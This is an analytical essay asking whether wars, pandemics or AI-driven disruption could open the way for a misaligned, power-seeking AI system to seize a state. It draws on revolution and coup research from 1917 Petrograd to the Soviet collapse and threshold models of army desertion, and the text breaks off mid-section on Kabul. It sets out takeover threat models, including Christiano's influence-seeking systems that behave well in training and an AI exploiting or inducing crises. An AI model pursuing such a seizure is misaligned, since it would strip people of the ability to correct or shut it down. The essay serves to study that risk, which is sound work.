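# Could crises in the age of AI weaken states enough for an AI system to seize power?

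## The question and where it comes from

In the October Revolution of 1917, the Bolsheviks, a Marxist party led by Vladimir Lenin, overthrew Russia's Provisional Government. The overthrow took place in Petrograd, then the capital and now Saint Petersburg, between 24 and 26 October (6 to 8 November in the modern calendar). The Bolsheviks are the standard example of a vanguard, a small, disciplined armed organisation that tries to take state power without first winning a majority. When Russians elected a Constituent Assembly a few weeks later, Lenin's party won about a quarter of the seats, and the new government dissolved the assembly after one day.

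The revolution is relevant to AI safety because an AI system that sought power against its developers' wishes would probably start, as the Bolsheviks did, with far fewer resources than a state. Small groups in that position nearly always lose. Those that won mostly did so where war had exhausted the state and the army no longer obeyed orders. Similar conditions might arise from a war between great powers (the few states with worldwide military reach, today chiefly the United States, China and Russia), mass unemployment, a pandemic or disruption caused by AI itself.

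### Petrograd, October 1917

The Bolsheviks had over 20,000 Red Guards, armed volunteers largely from the factories, and sailors from the Baltic Fleet joined them. The government counted on about 10,000 people, most of them military cadets. The Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia's *October Revolution (October Armed Revolt) of 1917* gives these figures and puts the city's garrison at 150,000 soldiers. So the result depended on the garrison, which did almost nothing for the government.

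In 1905 the garrison had stayed loyal to the Tsar and saved the monarchy. By 1917, according to *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*, the war had used up the trained guards regiments, and the barracks were full of poorly trained wartime recruits who wanted most of all to avoid the front. After the Tsar fell in February, the Petrograd Soviet, an elected council of workers and soldiers, told units to put their weapons under elected committees and to obey the government only when its orders did not conflict with the Soviet's.

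Even so, a first attempt failed in July. Pro-Bolshevik regiments came out to overthrow the government, and for a while hardly any troops would defend it. But several important regiments stayed in their barracks. Then word came that loyal troops were on their way from the front, and the authorities released evidence purporting to show that Lenin was a German agent. Neutral regiments went over to the government, and the rising collapsed.

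Two things changed the soldiers' minds between July and October. In late August General Lavr Kornilov, the army's commander-in-chief, tried to set up a military dictatorship, and many soldiers concluded that the prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, had been plotting with him. In early October Kerensky ordered garrison units to prepare for transfer to the front. Almost all the major regiments that had refused to follow the Bolsheviks in July now pledged support to the Soviet, which the Bolsheviks had since won control of.

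The Bolsheviks took over the garrison mostly by administrative means. The Soviet had set up a Military Revolutionary Committee, officially to defend the city, but the Bolsheviks directed it. From 20 October the committee replaced the government's commissars in regiments and arms depots with its own. On 21 October it demanded the right to approve all orders to the troops. The district commander refused, and almost the entire garrison then agreed to treat any order without the committee's signature as invalid. Leon Trotsky, who chaired the Soviet, later judged that this had settled at least three-quarters of the outcome before the insurrection proper began.

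Over the following days the committee's forces occupied the bridges, railway stations, telephone exchange and state bank. In Trotsky's later history, a city official tells Kerensky that the Bolsheviks are "meeting nowhere the slightest resistance on the part of the government troops." About 11,000 people took part in the operation against the Winter Palace, where about 2,700 cadets, Cossacks and women soldiers guarded the ministers. The trams kept running, the theatres stayed open and, according to the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia, 46 people died in the city during the whole takeover.

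A slightly stronger government might have survived. *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power* argues that a few well-armed and disciplined units might have been enough to stop the Bolsheviks. Nobody can test that, but the events of July give it some support, because the mere news that loyal troops were on the march had brought the city's neutral regiments over to the government's side.

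*Violence to Velvet* (2017), an article on the revolution's centenary, largely rejects the idea that the Bolsheviks were a small group. It argues that they relied on vast movements of workers, peasants and soldiers, that the government's authority "evaporated", and that the word "coup" misses most of what happened. The party's own reports from the weeks before describe weaker support. At a meeting on 15 October, only eight of nineteen district representatives thought the masses were ready to fight. One organiser reported that people in his district would come out if the Soviet asked them to, but that few would do so for the party. Both accounts can be right, because millions wanted peace and land and trusted the Soviet to get them, while a much smaller organisation acted in the Soviet's name. October is therefore a less clear precedent for a takeover by a tiny group than it first appears,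 since the Bolsheviks acted through an institution that soldiers already obeyed.

Taking the capital did not give the Bolsheviks the country either. Origins' *The October Revolution in Russia* (2017) calls overthrowing the government "the easy part", and three years of civil war followed. About 10.5 million people died in it, according to *Violence to Velvet*, compared with two million Russian deaths in the First World War. The garrison helped little in that fighting. The Bolsheviks relied more on the sailors and Red Guards, so they still needed a force of their own that would fight.

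### How often small groups win

Anyone who reasons from October 1917 alone will badly overrate a vanguard's chances of seizing power. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) covers mass campaigns since 1900 that sought to remove a national leadership or win territorial independence. Of the violent campaigns that had ended by 2019, about 26 percent succeeded, 61 percent failed, and the rest partly succeeded. Since 2010, 8 percent of violent campaigns have succeeded. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones over the whole period, mainly because they drew in more people and so led more of those on the government's side to defect.

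Even the 26 percent figure is too high for this question. It covers movements with mass participation, and it counts colonies that won independence along with governments that fell. It also leaves out groups that collapsed before anyone recorded them. In *How Insurgency Begins*, Lewis identified all sixteen rebel groups that formed in Uganda after 1986. None overthrew the government, and twelve could not hold a base on Ugandan soil for more than a month or two. One widely used dataset of armed conflicts contains only seven of the sixteen, and another contains one, because the standard datasets include a conflict only after it has killed a minimum number of people.

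The result is more telling because Uganda was not a strong state in those years. Lewis's explanation is that a new rebel group has few people and few weapons, so even a weak army can destroy it once a handful of villagers report who the rebels are and where they sleep. We don't know whether an AI system would be exposed in the same way. Judging by the record, though, the starting assumption about any small actor that tries to seize a state should be that it will lose, probably early.

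Lenoe (2017), a historian, points out in *Russia's October Revolution not what Marx had in mind* that every successful home-grown Communist revolution took place in a poor agricultural country that a richer and more technologically advanced enemy was attacking or had colonised. Russia was losing to Germany, China had been through a century of conflict with European and Japanese imperialists, and Vietnam was a French colony. In each country, the traditional elites had failed first. Lenoe also thinks that without the First World War, any Russian revolution would have ended far more moderately. Cuba, another of Lenoe's cases, fits less well, since no foreign army was attacking it in the 1950s. A list of successes also cannot show how many invaded or colonised countries never had such a revolution. The list supports the claim that a broken state helps a vanguard a great deal, but it falls well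 short of showing that a broken state is enough.

Coups depend on the army in a similar way. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, an analysis of how human plotters could use AI, says that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

### Misaligned and power-seeking AI

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the system and keeps the changes that score better on some measure. A system can score well for reasons its developers never had in mind. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It is power-seeking if it also acts to gain and keep influence, such as money, computing power, access to other systems or authority over decisions. "Goal" here means a pattern in what the system does across many situations,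 so a system can have goals without having feelings or ambitions in the human sense.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential explanation of why training would produce a system that seeks influence. If training comes across a system that understands its situation and seeks influence, that system will do well in training, because doing well is a good way to be trusted with more. From the outside, it looks the same as a system that just does its job. Such systems might be common, because many different goals lead to seeking influence and few match the one intended. Testing for good behaviour may not remove them, since a careless test rewards whatever looks good.

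Christiano also saw some hope in the gradual way training changes systems, because a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He wrote "I don't know" about how often influence-seeking systems would appear, but he found it very plausible that they would appear by default.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expected an unrecoverable catastrophe to come during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He expected this partly because recovery would first become impossible during such a period. For example, a society might hand more of its work to automated systems each year, so that the largest shock it could survive kept shrinking. If shocks came in bursts, the first one too big to survive would probably arrive during a burst.

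Christiano's other reason was that the shock itself can start the breakdown. Some automated systems fail when they meet conditions unlike those they trained on. Their failures make the disturbance bigger, which pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions, and frightened people add to the failures. Until then, influence-seeking systems had gained influence by cooperating, but once the old institutions cannot recover, they gain more by securing a position in whatever comes next. The result is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably correct, restrict or shut down an AI system.

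This argument rests on plausibility, not data, and its first step depends on the pace of change. If AI abilities jumped within weeks, a society could pass the point of no return in a month with no other crisis. Christiano conceded something close to this when he wrote that, with fast enough progress, events would look more like the familiar picture of a sudden takeover. The essay also describes a cascade of failures more than a planned seizure of government, so it only partly supports the idea of an AI vanguard. However, one of its quieter scenarios resembles Petrograd, in that armies and bureaucracies become heavily automated, and one day military leaders issue an order and it is ignored.

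### The argument in four premises

The historical pattern and the worry about AI together give an argument with four premises. It uses two terms that need defining. An elite split is a division among the officials, officers and wealthy backers a government depends on, deep enough that some of them stop defending it. Kerensky's break with Kornilov is an example. Army disintegration is the point at which enough units desert, surrender or stand aside that the government can no longer use force.

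1. Vanguards that took power succeeded because of war, elite split and army disintegration.
2. Crises in the age of AI could recreate these conditions in states that matter.
3. A misaligned, power-seeking AI system could use the opening, meaning the limited period in which a government is much easier to overthrow than usual.
4. Such a system could also cause the crisis itself, which would make it an induced crisis: one that an actor brings about on purpose in order to create an opening.

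The evidence gets thinner further down the list. Historians and political scientists can check explanations of why vanguards won against archives and a century of cases. No AI system has taken over a state, so claims about how one could exploit or start a crisis rest on reasoning and on how AI systems behave in much smaller settings.

The argument also depends heavily on the phrase "states that matter." The revolutions Lenoe discusses happened in poor agricultural countries. The states whose fall would do most to put an AI system beyond human control are the great powers and the countries that house large numbers of AI chips, and most of these are rich. Someone who accepts the whole account of 1917 can still deny that the United States or China could come to resemble Russia in that year.

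One objection to the historical premise is that a small force may not need a crisis to seize power. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argued that small forces with a modest edge in technology and cunning have conquered large parts of the world, and that an AI system might do the same. Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168. When readers objected that the conquests owed much to disease, Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

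The withdrawal seems too quick for two of the three cases. Pizarro arrived during a civil war and a plague, and by the final assault on the Aztec capital, smallpox was spreading and Cortés had at least 80,000 native allies. Afonso, the Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean, supports Kokotajlo's view better because neither plague nor civil war explains his victories, though he sought strategic ports and did not topple the empires behind them. If Kokotajlo is nonetheless right, a power-seeking AI system with a large enough advantage would not need a crisis, and stable governments would offer less protection than the history of vanguards suggests.

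## What makes a state weak, and how often it happens

A state can be weak in three ways, and it can have one weakness without the others. It can have low capacity, a fragile regime or a temporary opening. State capacity is a state's lasting ability to tax, administer, police and defend its territory. A regime is the people and rules that control the state at a given time, and it can fall while the tax offices, courts and police keep working for its successor. An opening is a period of weakness that lasts weeks, months or at most a few years. Russia in 1917 was weak in all three ways. Its army and administration were exhausted, few people felt bound to obey the provisional government, and the war was going badly.

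The political scientist Mark Beissinger makes much the same distinction between capacity and openings in *Location and Rebellion*, though he calls openings "political opportunities". He adds that an opening helps only those who notice it. A government's opponents can miss a real opening, or act on one that doesn't exist.

### One kind of weakness without the others

Uganda's government had low capacity after 1986, yet it outlasted all sixteen of the rebel groups that Lewis traced. Uganda is a clearer example of a low-capacity state surviving than India, which is better known. India's enduring democracy emerged in 1947, when incomes were extremely low (Przeworski 2004), but the country had inherited a trained civil service from British rule, so its poverty did not necessarily mean low capacity.

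The regimes in Iran in 1979 and Tunisia in 2010 were vulnerable, even though neither country had just lost a war and Iran's oil revenue paid for one of the largest armies in the region. The Shah had ruled since 1941 and Tunisia's president since 1987, and large parts of both populations wanted them gone. Beissinger mentions both countries' revolutions as well-known examples that began without an opening. In Laczó's interview *Mark R. Beissinger*, Beissinger describes corrupt, repressive governments with long-serving leaders as the usual targets of modern urban revolutions.

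An opening on its own is harder to find, partly because people tend to recognise openings only after someone has used them. The United States in January 2021 comes fairly close. The losing presidential candidate refused to concede, and a crowd broke into the Capitol while Congress was certifying the result. Beissinger told Laczó that if the riot had overturned the election, a revolutionary response from part of the public was "fully conceivable". Nobody doubted that the American state could still collect taxes and command its army. Kaufman (2025), in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, credits Congress, the courts, the press, civil society and opponents within the president's own party with containing the challenge. The example isn't pure, since Beissinger thinks the regime had also become more vulnerable under Donald Trump.

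These distinctions are important to the premise about "states that matter" because the great powers and the countries with the most AI chips mostly have high capacity. If they are in danger, it is probably because their regimes are vulnerable or an opening occurs.

### The theory that revolutions follow state breakdown

The most influential modern theory of revolution is about state capacity. In *France, Russia, China* (1976), the sociologist Theda Skocpol studied the great social revolutions in those three countries. She defined a social revolution as a rapid change to a country's institutions and class structure, carried out partly by uprisings from below. She compared the three with failed revolutions, such as Russia's in 1905, and with countries that modernised without a social revolution, such as Japan and Germany.

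In Skocpol's explanation, a partly modern bureaucracy governed all three countries together with a landowning class that kept the peasants under control locally. Foreign rivals with stronger economies forced the government to spend more on its army. To find the money, it had to tax the landowners or reform agriculture at their expense, and the landowners could often block both. When the pressure became too great, the administration and the army stopped functioning, and peasants could act on the grievances they had always had. She thinks organised revolutionaries could have much influence on events only after this happened. Russia was slightly different, because its government had been industrialising the country with some success since the 1890s and was overwhelmed only by the First World War.

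Skocpol summed this up with a line borrowed from the historian Christopher Lasch: "not oppression, but weakness, breeds revolution". Her later book, *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), adds that nobody caused the breakdowns of 1789, 1911 and 1917 on purpose, neither revolutionaries nor powerful groups inside the old regimes. This is evidence against the fourth premise, that an AI system could cause the crisis it needs, but it is weak because it covers only three cases and the revolutionaries had very limited means.

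Jack Goldstone, another sociologist, gave more weight to conflict among elites. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, argues that most states contain people with the motive and resources to rebel, but that almost every state has far more military power than they do. On this view, a united and competent regime can defeat any insurgency, and rebels win only where divisions among the elite have paralysed the government. This is the elite split from the first premise. One can find divisions in almost any government after it has fallen, so testing the theory requires measuring division beforehand.

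In *The Evolving Study of Revolution* (2023), Beissinger criticises Skocpol's generation of scholars for determinism, the belief that the right conditions make a revolution more or less inevitable. He also told Laczó that the field had relied too much on a few famous cases. Studies that cover only France, Russia and China miss the many countries that, he said, have had both the conditions and a possible trigger without a revolution.

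### Beissinger's test

To avoid this problem, Beissinger compiled a dataset of 345 revolutionary episodes, including those that failed. *Location and Rebellion* uses the 293 that took place in independent countries between 1900 and 2014. He classed 123 of them as mainly rural and 170 as mainly urban.

Beissinger assessed each country's capacity in the year before a revolution broke out, using seventeen measures that included soldiers per head, tax revenue, post offices and road density. On a general index of capacity from 0 to 1, countries averaged 0.42 before rural revolutions and 0.56 before urban ones, compared with a world average of 0.57. Countries also had more soldiers before urban revolutions, about 10 per thousand people, compared with 8 worldwide and 5 before rural revolutions.

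These averages might only reflect that poor countries have both weak states and large rural populations. So Beissinger ran statistical models on 165 countries that accounted for income per person, population, level of democracy and the passage of time. Low state capacity still predicted rural revolutions. The clearest results came from measures of how far the state reached into society. Rural revolutions were more likely in countries with less control of territory, lower primary school enrolment, and fewer post offices and roads. The general index of state capacity had no detectable effect on urban revolutions, and neither did any other measure except road density. Urban revolutions were more likely in countries with more roads.

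This is probably because rural rebels need somewhere to hide, and a state with few police, roads and officials in the countryside leaves them plenty of room. A capital city is the most dangerous place to rebel, because the state is strongest there and rebels can't hide from it. Rebels there are also the most dangerous to the government, because they are within walking distance of the ministries and can hear about and act on a disputed election or a revolution in a neighboring country sooner.

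Openings showed the opposite pattern. The table gives Beissinger's figures for five kinds of opening. The last column is the risk of an urban revolution when the opening was present divided by the risk when it was absent, so 1.0 means no difference.

| Opening | Share of rural episodes | Share of urban episodes | Relative risk of urban revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political reform | 8% | 22% | 1.8 (could be chance) |
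| Contested election under authoritarian rule | 8% | 16% | 1.6 |
| International wave of revolutions | 16% | 48% | 1.8 |
| War with another country | 17% | 20% | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Financial crisis | 13% | 26% | 1.0 (could be chance) |
| Any of these | 46% | 76% | 4.6 |

The presence of at least one opening more than quadrupled the risk of an urban revolution but had no clear effect on the risk of a rural one. When Beissinger tested the openings one at a time, only contested elections under authoritarian rule and international waves had an effect he could distinguish from chance. Political reform also had one when he counted only revolutions that were entirely urban. He could not distinguish the effect of war or financial crisis from chance, whichever way he separated urban from rural revolutions.

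The combined figure is much larger than any of the separate ones, probably in part because it uses a different comparison group. The figure for elections compares election years with all other years, including those with a war or a wave of revolutions, whereas the combined figure compares years that had some opening with years that had none.

The result for war counts against the argument about AI, which gives war a leading role. But it shouldn't be given too much weight, because Beissinger's measure records only whether a country suffered battle deaths in a foreign war the year before. It doesn't distinguish an invasion from a distant expedition, or a defeat from a victory. He also notes that wars between states have become much rarer since 1945, so they have had fewer chances to contribute to revolutions. The result for waves also calls for some caution, because Beissinger identified the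 waves himself, and a wave is visible only because revolutions broke out. The waves therefore partly overlap with the revolutions they are supposed to predict.

Even so, Skocpol's rule seems to hold for mainly rural revolutions but not for mainly urban ones. High state capacity used to be decent protection against the most common kind of revolution, because 55 percent of revolutionary episodes before 1985 were mainly rural. It no longer is, because more than two-thirds of episodes since then have been mainly urban.

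### What the data leave out

None of this directly measures a vanguard's chances. Laczó quotes Beissinger's definition of a revolution as "a mass siege of an established government by its own population". That definition excludes coups by officers and small armed groups that act without a crowd, and it would also exclude an AI system acting alone.

Most of the urban revolutions in the dataset were armed before 1985, but three-quarters of those since then have been unarmed, the reverse of the earlier share. Unarmed revolutions work by filling the centre of a capital with so many people that the government hesitates to shoot. Beissinger told Laczó that armed risings in capitals very rarely succeeded as governments acquired more firepower during the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. An opportunity that allows half a million people to fill a square may therefore be of little use to a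 few hundred people with guns. October 1917 falls somewhere between these two cases, because the Bolsheviks acted through the Soviet.

The analysis also covers only whether revolts break out, not whether they succeed. The risk of one can still be small after a fourfold increase. If a country had a 1 percent chance of an urban revolution in an ordinary year, an opening would raise it to between 4 and 5 percent, and the government might well survive the revolution.

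So the data show that a strong state can face a sudden and serious challenge. But such an opening may not help a small organisation as much as it helps a crowd, and the record of small groups suggests that it usually doesn't help them enough to succeed.

### How often states break down

Goldstone and colleagues, working for the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force, counted 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than half a million people. The episodes included civil wars, mass killings by governments, sudden losses of central authority and reversals of democracy. An episode began in 1.9 percent of the roughly 7,500 country-years in the period, where a country-year is one country observed for one year.

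The rate of state breakdown must be a good deal lower, because many of the episodes were civil wars that the government survived, or coups that replaced an elected government but left the state intact. The episodes were also unevenly spread, with 49 of the 141 in Sub-Saharan Africa and 23 in Europe and the former Soviet Union combined.

To find out what preceded these episodes, the researchers used a method from the study of rare diseases. They matched each of 117 outbreaks with three stable countries from the same region and year, then looked for differences two years before the outbreak. With just four factors, they could correctly classify the cases as unstable or stable about 80 percent of the time in each group: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in four or more neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority.

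Regime type mattered most. Full democracies had a low risk of instability, and so did full autocracies such as China. The full democracies included every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The risk was higher for regimes in between, especially what the researchers called partial democracies with factionalism. These countries hold competitive but flawed elections, and hostile blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Their odds of instability were about 37 times those of a full autocracy, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 101.

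Because outbreaks are so rare, most of the model's warnings would be false even with 80 percent accuracy. In 1,000 country-years there would be about 19 outbreaks. A model this accurate would catch 15 of them but also raise around 180 false alarms, so only about one warning in thirteen would be right. The model is much better at identifying safe countries than at predicting which of the others will have an outbreak.

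It has also become less accurate over time. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested it on later years and found that its accuracy had peaked in 1995–2004, the period on which its creators had checked it. It did relatively poorly afterwards, and the Arab uprisings of 2011 were not the only reason. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. This matters a great deal for arguments about AI, which involve causes that no past dataset contains.

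### Are rich democracies safe?

In the best-known finding on the safety of rich countries, Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy had ever failed in a country with an income per person above $6,055, the level Argentina had reached before its 1976 coup. According to Kaufman, more recent studies also find that rich, long-established democracies very rarely break down. By his figures, the richest country to slide from democracy into authoritarian rule is Hungary, with an income per person of about $25,700 in 2024, compared with about $89,700 in the United States. Kaufman places Hungary below Przeworski and Limongi's threshold, though that depends on how one converts their $6,055 into today's prices.

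Przeworski later combined income with how often a country has changed its governing party through elections. Using both, he puts the probability that American democracy would die at 1 in 1.8 million country-years in *Two days in Adam Przeworski's Diary* (2025).

That number is not a reliable estimate of the risk. *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a blog post, questions whether so small a probability can be measured from a hundred or so democracies. It suggests that the figure came from a logistic regression, which fits a curve to the known cases. The United States has had more changes of party than any other country, so it sits at the far end of the curve, where there are hardly any cases to check the curve against. A rule of thumb gives a better idea of what the record can support. If rich democracies had gone through 1,000 country-years without a failure, the true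 risk could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 per year.

Przeworski doesn't rely on the number either. In the same entry, from February 2025, he writes that neither his theory nor his statistics equip him to understand what was happening in Washington. The United States has since lost its V-Dem Institute classification as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years (*Democracy Report 2026*, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) explains that V-Dem still classes it as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections. Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2025), in *The Price of American Authoritarianism*, go further and call the country competitive authoritarian, meaning that parties still compete in elections but those in office routinely abuse their power.

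If they are right, two of the findings above look less reassuring. The United States would have moved out of the safest category in the Task Force's model and towards the most dangerous one, and its elections would begin to resemble the contested authoritarian elections that Beissinger found to be openings. However, the United States has low infant mortality and is not surrounded by countries at war, and Kaufman lists several obstacles to one-person rule, including the courts and the states' role in running elections.

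In any case, the income threshold concerns the survival of democracy, and a democracy can die without anyone overthrowing the state. In rich countries, an elected leader who dismantles the checks on his own power is a more likely danger than a sudden collapse like that of Germany's Weimar Republic. *How Democracies End*, The Common Reader's review of one of Przeworski's books, calls such a collapse highly unlikely. If an elected leader did dismantle those checks, the army, police and tax authorities would still be working afterwards, for a different kind of regime. The threshold is the most quoted evidence that modern states are safe, but it doesn't apply to Russia or China, two of the three great powers, because they are not democracies.

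### The Soviet Union in 1991

There have been too few great powers to calculate a useful base rate for them. Three countries observed for a century give only 300 country-years. But one great power, the Soviet Union, broke up within living memory, in 1991. Six years earlier it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, several million soldiers and a security service that had crushed almost all organised opposition. It had not lost a major war, although it had withdrawn from Afghanistan in 1989 after nearly a decade of fighting.

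The Soviet Union broke up even though its regime type implied a low risk of instability. Goldstone and colleagues class repressive one-party states as full autocracies, the same group as China, and they count the Soviet break-up as an episode of instability. Beissinger's openings fit the case much better, because the Soviet Union had several within about two years: political reform, elections under authoritarian rule and an international wave of revolutions. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the country from 1985, relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections in 1989. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe that same year. In 1990 the fifteen republics that made up the union elected new parliaments, several of which wanted independence.

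That explains why the Soviet regime was in danger, but not why the state collapsed with it, when Iran and Tunisia both kept their states. Beissinger points out that in the communist countries of Europe the regime and the state were so closely joined that a change of regime could break the state as well. The Communist Party chose the officials, supervised the army and held the republics together. Once it lost its monopoly on power in 1990, little else could make a republic obey Moscow, and by 1991 some republics were withholding taxes from the central government. The political crisis came first and caused the state to lose, in about two years, capacity that had taken decades to build.

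The same reasoning might apply to China, where a communist party also runs the state. A regime crisis in China might be unlikely in any given year, but it could do far more damage to the state than a comparable crisis in the United States, where the civil service and the army have never depended on one party. This inference rests on a single case, which China's leaders have studied closely.

The Soviet collapse shows that power alone does not keep a state safe. It gives much less support to the idea that a small group could take over a powerful state, because the people who inherited the Soviet Union were already in office. In December 1991 the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve it. Russia took over the central ministries and most of the armed forces, and by 1996 the other republics had handed over the nuclear warheads left on their territory.

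One small group did try to seize power during the Soviet collapse. In August 1991 several senior officials, including the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, detained Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. On paper they commanded nearly every armed man in the country, but they gave up after three days.

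## Why armies and elites abandon a government

The officials who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 failed because too few soldiers would act on their orders. A government facing an armed revolt depends on its soldiers in the same way, because however large its army is, it can use only the units that turn out when called.

In *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943), the British writer Katharine Chorley compared many past revolutions and concluded that a government has "a decisive superiority which no rebel force can hope to overcome" if it fully controls its armed forces and can use them to full effect. Rasler, Thompson and Bou Nassif quote the passage with approval in *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath*. The Spectator's review, *Armies and Revolutions* (1944), called the book pioneering but noted that Chorley seemed to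 have worked only from secondary sources.

Her rule can easily become true by definition, because after any successful revolt one can say that the government must not have been in full control. Testing the rule requires measuring the army's loyalty separately from the revolt's outcome.

In *Rebellion, Revolution, and Armed Force* (1974), the sociologist D. E. H. Russell tried to measure how disloyal armies were in seven mass rebellions that succeeded, including Mexico's in 1911 and China's in 1949, and seven that failed, including Austria's and Spain's in 1934. She scored each army out of four on what share of the armed forces was disloyal, how far the disloyalty went and how early it came, then multiplied the three scores. If a third of an army (2) stood aside (2) halfway through the rebellion (2), the basic score would be 8 out of 64. If most of the army (3) fought for the rebels (4) from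 the first days (4), it would be 48.

Tilly's *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978) reports that the successful rebellions had much higher disloyalty scores on average, and that none succeeded without some disloyalty well before the end. But the scores of successful and failed rebellions overlapped. Burma's rebellion failed even though many soldiers supported it, and Cuba's succeeded in 1959 although only a few of the dictator Fulgencio Batista's soldiers changed sides, and did so late. There were also only seven successes. Even if they were a random sample, as many as a third of all successful rebellions could still occur without early disloyalty.

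A more serious objection is that soldiers may desert because they can see the rebels are winning. Tilly thinks Russell's scale mostly deals with this, because late desertions score very little. But the scale discounts them too much. Desertions in the last 5 percent of a rebellion count for nothing, which in a twenty-year war is the entire final year. An army that held out until the last two weeks of such a war and then dissolved could score zero.

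Later research mostly agrees with Chorley, though little of it tests her rule directly. Rasler and colleagues looked at 36 nonviolent revolts that brought down governments between 1958 and 2005, and concluded that most succeeded only because the military permitted it. They studied only successes, so their work doesn't show how often revolts fail against a loyal army. *Military Professionalization and the Decline of Revolts in South America* provides some evidence on that. At the start of the twentieth century, most South American governments built larger and better-trained armies, and revolts became much less common. They remained frequent in Bolivia, Ecuador and Paraguay, which had been slower to reform their armies.

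The rule doesn't hold when the rebels have a proper army. In Rwanda in 1994, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, which had thousands of trained soldiers and years of combat experience, defeated a government army that largely stayed together and retreated into Zaire. I know of no comparable case in which a few hundred armed people beat an army that was willing and able to fight them.

A vanguard starts with far less than that, so for a small group the army's loyalty comes close to deciding the matter.

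### Desertion as a coordination problem

Bad pay and dislike of the government can explain why soldiers want to leave, but not why an army that has put up with both for years collapses in a few days.

The timing makes more sense if each soldier is trying to guess what the others will do. A soldier who deserts while the army holds together may face a firing squad, and one who fights on after everyone else has left faces the victors almost alone. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, because each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Suppose a soldier thinks that punishment for desertion would be three times as bad as capture on the losing side. Deserting is then the better choice only if he thinks the government has more than a 75 percent chance of falling. If the rebels threaten to treat holdouts as harshly as the army treats deserters, the threshold drops to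 50 percent. His estimate of the government's chance of falling depends largely on how many others he expects to desert.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh applied this reasoning to coups in *Seizing Power*. Lawfare describes the two rival views he considers, one treating coups as battles, which the stronger side wins, and the other treating them as elections, in which officers back the side they prefer. Singh studied ten coups in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, as well as the Soviet attempt of 1991, and found that plotters tended to succeed when they could make their victory look inevitable, which he calls "making a fact". Australian Outlook explains that plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. Picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out, so a good bluff can win without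 much shooting.

The 1991 coup attempt in Moscow failed even though, according to The Strategy Bridge, all the high-level officers supported it, which is hard to explain if coups are decided like battles. The plotters did a poor job of making victory look likely. They did not detain Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, and the evening news showed him standing on a tank. At a televised press conference, their nominal leader's hands shook. Many officers waited to see what would happen, and a few units went over to Yeltsin.

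About half of coups succeed, but Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that this rate reveals little about how fragile governments are. In Capozza's model, plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept. The model gives weight to weapons, command over troops and a position close to the centre of power, but not to numbers alone. A vanguard outside the army usually lacks at least command over troops.

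### An army of 100 units

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on one participant. His example was a riot, but it works equally well for an army of 100 units. Each unit has a threshold, which is the number of other units that must desert before it will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one unit at each. The unit with a threshold of 0 deserts on its own, and the unit with a threshold of 1 follows. Those two desertions are enough for the unit with a threshold of 2 to desert, and this continues until all 100 have deserted.

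If the second unit's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first unit would still desert, but no other unit would follow a single deserter, so the other 99 would stay. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a survey of morale would show almost no difference between an army that collapses completely and one that loses a single unit.

The same process can be described with a function *F*(*r*), the number of units whose threshold is *r* or lower. If *r* units have deserted, *F*(*r*) will have deserted after the next step, and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the original army, *F*(*r*) is *r* + 1 until every unit has deserted. In the altered army, *F*(0) = 1 and *F*(1) = 1, so the process stops after one unit deserts.

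The altered army is still in danger because if the enemy destroys or bribes one more unit, two will be out of action and all the others will desert one by one. A false report of a second desertion would have the same effect if the units believed it.

Real armies are rarely this finely balanced. Some units would never desert, and soldiers know more about nearby units than distant ones. In June 2014, several Iraqi divisions collapsed as the Islamic State took Mosul with a much smaller force. The collapse stopped before it reached Baghdad, where Shia militias mobilised and many defenders expected no mercy if they lost.

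### Kabul, Damascus and Berlin

In 2021 the Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on its payroll, but many of them did not exist, and commanders collected their wages. The United States had agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 to withdraw. The Taliban then negotiated surrenders with individual posts, often through local elders, and offered money or safe passage. They captured their first provincial capital on 6 August 2021. Nine days later President Ashraf Ghani fled, and the Taliban entered Kabul almost unopposed.

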